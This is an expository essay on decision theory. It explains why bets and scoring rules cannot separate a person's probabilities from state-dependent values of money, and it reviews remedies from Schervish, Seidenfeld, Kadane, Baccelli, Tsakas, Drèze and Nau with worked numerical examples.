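A forecaster who pays in francs reports 1/2 and pays a penalty of 1/4 of a franc in every state. One who pays in crowns reports 1/4. The penalty is then 9/16 of a crown if the event happens and 1/16 of a crown if it does not. On the probabilities that belong to crowns, the expected penalty is 1/4 × 9/16 + 3/4 × 1/16 = 3/16 of a crown. (One sentence of the paper compares 3/16 with 1/2, but this is a misprint for 1/4.)

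We can check the gain in francs. A crown is worth half a franc on average when the event happens and one and a half francs when it does not, so the expected penalty is 1/2 × 9/16 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/16 × 3/2, which is again 3/16 of a franc. Choosing crowns helps the forecaster because the larger penalty is due when crowns are worth less.

More extreme currencies offer larger gains. If a unit is worth 10x⁹ francs, its average value is still one franc, but the forecaster reports a probability of 1/1024 and expects a penalty of less than a thousandth of a franc. A questioner who took this report as the forecaster's degree of belief would think that the forecaster had almost ruled out the event. Betting gives no such reason to choose a currency, because every fair bet has an average value of zero in all of them.

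The forecaster could also gain by choosing the scoring rule. Schervish and colleagues show that proper rules with a maximum penalty of 1 can make the expected penalty as close to zero as we like, whatever the forecaster believes.

Other kinds of forecast have the same problem. Some penalties lead people to report a median instead of a probability. With such a penalty, the forecaster in this example would report a median for x of 0.5 if penalized in francs and about 0.71 if penalized in crowns.

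A questioner who knows the exchange rate in every state still cannot always correct the report. To recover 1/2 from the reported 1/4, the questioner would also need to know how the forecaster spreads probability within each half of the interval, because the value of a crown varies there too. With finitely many states, it is enough to ask about each state separately. For example, Smith's yen probabilities are in the ratio 15:12:10. Multiplying them by the exchange rates of 100, 125 and 150 yen to the dollar gives three equal numbers, so his dollar probabilities are equal.

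This converts one currency's probabilities into another's but doesn't show which are Smith's. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane write that one cannot elicit a person's "true subjective probability" ("whatever that means") unless it happens to be the probability for a currency whose value is constant.

### When the currency makes no difference

Two currencies lead to the same forecast exactly when the quantity that the person is forecasting is uncorrelated with the exchange rate. To see why, let X be that quantity and let e be the value of a crown in francs. Writing E for an average taken with the probabilities that belong to francs, the forecast in crowns is

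E(Xe)/E(e).

This equals E(X), the forecast in francs, only if E(Xe) = E(X)E(e), that is, only if X and e are uncorrelated. For an event, X is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

If a crown is worth 2x francs, the event that x is below 1/2 fails this test, because a crown is then worth less than a franc. The event that x is between 1/4 and 3/4 passes because a crown's value varies within that range but averages one franc both inside and outside it, so the forecaster reports 1/2 in either currency. Similarly, in other decisions, if a crown is worth one franc on average, each option has the same expected loss in both currencies as long as its loss is uncorrelated with the exchange rate.

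Many ordinary forecasts probably meet this condition. The chance of rain in Pittsburgh has little to do with the value of the yen, so a forecaster there can report the same probability whether the penalties are in yen or dollars.

However, agreement between currencies does not show that either has constant value. If the husband's wife died, dollars and euros would both lose half their value to him, but the exchange rate between them need not change. He would report 2/3 in both currencies, which might wrongly reassure a questioner.

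Schervish and colleagues leave the minimax reversal as an open question. A minimax decision-maker has no probabilities, so they can't offset a change of currency by adjusting them, as a Bayesian can. The minimax decision-maker would need another way to find a unit of loss that has the same value in every state, or to allow for its changing value.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also leave open what happens when people make several decisions over time, or revise a decision after learning something new. Their analysis covers only the moment when someone decides and the moment when they pay. They suggest modelling exchange rates, which can change between one decision and the next, as random processes.

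## What further evidence could separate belief from value?

Smith's dollar bets reveal only the product of his probability for each state and the value of a dollar to him in that state. To separate the two factors, a questioner needs evidence about either his beliefs or his values that does not depend on the other.

### Lotteries with stated chances

In their 1990 companion paper, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane looked for evidence about values, using a simplified version of a method that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind published in 1983. The questioner asks about prize-state lotteries, hypothetical lotteries whose stated chances determine both the prize the person receives and the state that occurs. One lottery gives a 70% chance that a dollar trades for 100 yen and Smith has $1, and a 30% chance that a dollar trades for 150 yen and he has nothing. Smith's own opinion about the exchange rate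 should not affect how much he likes this lottery, because the lottery supplies the chances.

Savage's redescribed prizes also combined money with a state, but they produced impossible acts, such as one that gives "$50 and she has survived" in a state where she has died. Baccelli points out that no prize-state lottery is contradictory. The lottery selects the prize and the state together, so the two cannot conflict.

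Let R(x, s) be the stated chance of receiving prize x in state s. If a person's preferences among these lotteries obey the usual axioms of expected utility, the person ranks them by

Σ R(x, s) U(x, s),

where the sum runs over every combination of prize and state. These preferences determine U, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. They therefore show how the value of a dollar in s1 compares with its value in s3, which no bet could show.

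The method also needs a consistency axiom to ensure that Smith's hypothetical answers and his bets reflect the same values. Suppose two prize-state lotteries give s1 the same chance and differ only in what Smith receives there. The first gives him $1, and the second gives him an even chance of $3 or nothing. If he prefers the first lottery, he must also prefer an act that yields $1 in s1 to an otherwise identical act that yields the even chance there. The axiom applies only to comparisons of prizes within a state, so a dollar can still be worth more in one state than in another.

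The theorem is that, if both sets of preferences obey the expected-utility axioms and are consistent with each other, only one probability fits them, provided that the prize matters to the person in every state. To see why, let w(x, s) be the contribution that prize x in state s makes to the ranking of acts. Within each state, consistency makes w a rescaled version of U, and the scaling factor is proportional to the probability:

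P(s) ∝ [w($1, s) − w($0, s)] / [U($1, s) − U($0, s)].

Acts supply the top of the fraction and prize-state lotteries supply the bottom.

We can assume that $0 is equally good for Smith in every state. The questioner asks what chance of "$1 and s3", with $0 otherwise, would be just as good as "$1 and s1" for certain, and asks the same about "$1 and s2".

| Chance that matches "$1 and s1" | Chance that matches "$1 and s2" | Value of $1 in s1, s2 and s3 | Smith's probabilities |
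|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 5/6 | 100:125:150 | 15/37, 12/37, 10/37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1:1:1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Because Smith's dollar odds are equal, his probability multiplied by the value of a dollar is the same in all three states. If he gives the answers in the top row, the yen has constant value and his probabilities are in the ratio 1/100 : 1/125 : 1/150, or 15:12:10. If he gives the answers in the bottom row, the dollar has constant value. Smith can now express what was "ineffable" in Savage's language by being indifferent between "$1 and s1" and "$1 and s3".

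The method also helps with the political expert who would pay nothing for a ticket worth $100 if a candidate she dreads wins. If she would not care whether she had $100 or nothing after he won, her price reflects her values, and her probability for his victory remains unknown. If she would rather have the $100, she must think he has no chance.

Identifying two people's utilities does not make their opinions easy to combine. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) showed that two Bayesians generally have no joint Bayesian compromise that respects their shared preferences, even when their utilities are state-dependent and identified in this way.

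### Comparisons that nobody could face

When Smith says that "$1 and s1" for certain is as good as a two-thirds chance of "$1 and s3", he compares a world in which s1 is certain with one in which s1 may be impossible. Baccelli objects that no real choice corresponds to this comparison.

Baccelli sorts prize-state lotteries by the probabilities they give to the states. If two lotteries both use the husband's actual probability for his wife's survival, choosing between them is like choosing between ordinary acts. If both use some other probability, the husband can ask himself what he would choose if he held that belief. But he cannot even imagine choosing between "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed", because each option presents a different outcome as certain and a person acts on one set of beliefs at a time. Comparing only lotteries with the same probabilities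 would avoid this difficulty, but Baccelli cites a proof that such comparisons do not identify beliefs uniquely.

Baccelli argues that, when people cannot influence the event in question, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices, because the rival probability-utility pairs imply the same choices. This is a criticism of economists' "revealed preference" approach, not a rejection of the method. That approach allows only statements about preference that one can translate into statements about choice.

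People almost certainly have these preferences. The husband would surely rather have his wife alive and no money than $100 and her death, although nobody could offer him the exchange. But the method needs exact answers such as 2/3, and a questioner can't check those against any actual choice.

A questioner who accepts such answers about values might also ask directly about beliefs. The statistician Morris DeGroot took the relation "at least as likely as" as basic, instead of deriving it from preferences. A questioner could ask Smith whether s1 is at least as likely as a spinner stopping in the marked part of a dial, then adjust the marked part until he judged the two equally likely. Smith would win nothing either way, so the value of a dollar would not matter. Economists usually prefer to infer beliefs from preferences, partly, as Baccelli explains, to ensure that the person is ready to act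 on those beliefs.

### A drug trial as a proxy

The economist Elias Tsakas returns to ordinary choices in *Belief identification by proxy*, which the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted in 2025. In his example, Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, has left a man completely paralysed. His wife wonders whether he will recover within a year, and extra money would be worth more to her if he did.

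Suppose she is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. With the insurance, she would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he did not. Anyone who assumes that money has the same value to her whether or not he recovers will infer that she gives recovery a probability of 0.90.

Now suppose the husband takes part in a trial of a new drug. His wife knows that he had a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he received. Tsakas uses the treatment as a "proxy" for recovery. The questioner asks her how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. A scoring rule rewards her for the accuracy of only the answer that matches the outcome.

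This avoids the earlier difficulty with scoring rules, because both possible penalties for an answer fall due in the same state. Suppose that a unit of penalty costs her g in utility if he recovers, and that p is her probability that he received the drug, given that he recovers. If she answers q, her expected cost in that state is

g[p(1−q)² + (1−p)q²].

The factor g multiplies both penalties, so her best answer is q = p whatever its size.

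Suppose she answers 0.80 for the case in which he recovers and 0.40 for the case in which he does not. If r is her overall probability for recovery, her answers must average to the known chance that he received the drug:

0.80r + 0.40(1−r) = 0.50.

This gives r = 0.25, and we can fill in the rest of her beliefs.

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
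| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The overall figure of 0.25 is partly based on her hopes for the drug. A placebo should leave his chances as they were before the trial, so her original belief is her probability that he recovers given the placebo, which is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10.

The woman whose insurance decision suggested a probability of 0.90 therefore has a probability of 0.10. The two figures are consistent only if money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he does not. Tsakas chose the numbers for illustration, but if a real person's answers implied such a factor, the assumptions would be worth rechecking.

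### What her choices cannot test

The method has four conditions.

| Condition | In the example | Can choices test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The person has no stakes in the proxy once the state is known | Given his health, she does not care which treatment he received | No |
| Some event involving the proxy leaves the person's original belief unchanged | Learning that he received the placebo would not change her view of his chances | No |
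| The person's probabilities for the proxy match known chances | She gives the drug a probability of 0.50 | No |
| The person's beliefs about the proxy, given each state, are linearly independent | Her answers of 0.80 and 0.40 differ | Yes, if the person has no stakes in the proxy |

Linear independence means that the beliefs for any one state are not a sum of multiples of the beliefs for the others. With two states, it requires only that the two answers differ. If the wife had answered 0.50 both times, every value of r would have satisfied the equation. The proxy needs at least as many possible outcomes as there are states, so a two-way treatment could not identify Smith's probabilities for three exchange rates. Tsakas proves that, when the other three conditions hold, the method identifies the person's belief if and only if linear independence holds.

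The untestable conditions could fail. If the drug had lasting side effects, the wife would care which treatment her husband had received even after he recovered. If he knew about the trial, the placebo itself might improve his chances. A questioner could then use another proxy, such as a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that correlates with recovery. The wife never knew whether he had the gene, so her original belief would be the overall probability rather than the probability given one outcome.

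Tsakas also describes a way to construct a proxy. The questioner puts a green ball in an urn for each expert who predicts recovery and a red ball for each who predicts paralysis, then adds equal numbers of meaningless green and red balls. After drawing a green ball, the questioner tells the wife what proportion of the green balls represent predictions. She then reports how likely the drawn ball is to represent a prediction, first supposing that her husband recovers and then supposing that he does not. Her original belief is her probability for recovery if the ball is meaningless. The questioner would have to keep her from knowing, for example, how many meaningless balls were in the urn, because she could then work out how many experts had predicted recovery, and this might change her belief.

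If the wife said 0.45 and 0.40, no weighted average of them could equal 0.50, so at least one condition would be false. But answers that fit do not prove that the conditions hold. The general result about rival probability-utility pairs still applies when the states include the treatment, and only the assumptions about the proxy exclude the rivals. These assumptions are more plausible than the one they replace, since it is much easier to believe that the wife does not care which pill her husband took than that she does not care whether he can walk. Tsakas compares using a proxy to using instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace an assumption that is hard to defend with an easier one about a carefully chosen variable.

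The comparison with instrumental variables also suggests a weakness, since estimates are unreliable when the instrument is only loosely related to the variable of interest. If the wife answered 0.55 and 0.45, her overall probability for recovery would be 0.50. Changing the 0.45 to 0.48 would reduce that overall probability to 0.29. Tsakas acknowledges that people make mistakes in updating their beliefs and reasoning about contingencies, but treats these as separate problems. Such mistakes would matter a great deal here, because the calculation can magnify even a small one.

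Other choice-based methods are harder to apply to a case like this. Edi Karni's 1999 method gives an estimate that approaches a person's belief as the payments grow without limit, so it requires enormous or hypothetical sums. Jay Lu's 2019 method uses many choices that a person makes after receiving independent signals. Tsakas notes that this suits repeated decisions such as loan approvals, but not a single event such as one man's recovery.

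### Influencing the event

Theorists usually assume that people cannot affect the events they bet on. An archer who will get $100 if he misses a target may miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet is a poor guide to how good he thinks his aim is. Jacques Drèze, who published Aumann's letter, saw as early as 1961 that such influence could also help to identify beliefs.

Suppose the archer hits the target with probability 0.8 when he tries to hit it and 0.1 when he tries to miss. A rival account of his choices would multiply his probabilities for a hit by some number a and his probabilities for a miss by some number b, then adjust the value of money in each state to compensate. Under the rival account, his probabilities must still add up to 1 whichever he tries to do:

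0.8a + 0.2b = 1

0.1a + 0.9b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, so there is no rival. If the archer could not influence the result, there would be one equation and infinitely many solutions. Baccelli proves a general version, which requires the person's acts to produce as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. He assumes that any disutility from exerting influence is the same however the person uses it, and that the value of money in a given state does not depend on the act.

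Drèze and Aldo Rustichini wrote in 2004 that one can separate probability from state-dependent utility only to the extent that the person can influence the states. That would rule out separating them for Smith, who cannot move the exchange rate, and for the husband if another surgeon is operating on his wife.

Baccelli later argued that influence is not necessary, because the same algebra applies to some people who do not maximise expected utility. For example, a person might have probabilities for rain ranging from 0.3 to 0.5 and judge each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. If money has constant value, this person uses 0.3 when buying a rain ticket and 0.5 when selling one. The rival account must then satisfy 0.3a + 0.7b = 1 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 1, whose only solution is again a = b = 1.

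Baccelli still has to assume that the value of money in a state does not depend on the act, and the result does not help with people like Smith who maximise expected utility with a single probability. The range from 0.3 to 0.5 may also reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as an opinion about rain. If so, the method has separated belief from the value of money but not from that dislike.

### Whether there is a true probability to find

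Robert Nau responds by giving up on separating belief from value. We can predict the husband's bets from the product of probability and value in each state, without knowing either factor separately. In 2001 Nau wrote that "true probability" makes sense only as a basic notion that people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

Baccelli replies that an expert's belief can matter for its own sake, as the surgeon's does to his wife when she decides whether to have the operation. He adds that economists often assume that several people start with the same beliefs, or that an investor has particular beliefs about returns. They cannot apply the resulting theorems to anyone whose beliefs they cannot identify.

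Tsakas assumes that people have actual beliefs, whether or not anyone can observe them. He notes that his mathematics would also work for someone who rejected this assumption and defined the wife's belief as the probability that his model attributes to her. If 0.10 were her belief by definition, however, side effects and the placebo effect could make the model fit poorly but couldn't make that number wrong.

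In 2013, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane published their own doubt about what a "true subjective probability" means, and it seems strongest in Smith's case. He may never have considered whether a dollar matters more to him when it buys 100 yen or when it buys 150, and there may be no fact for a questioner to discover. The husband, by contrast, can probably tell us that money would mean less to him after his wife's death, even if he could not say that it would mean exactly half as much.
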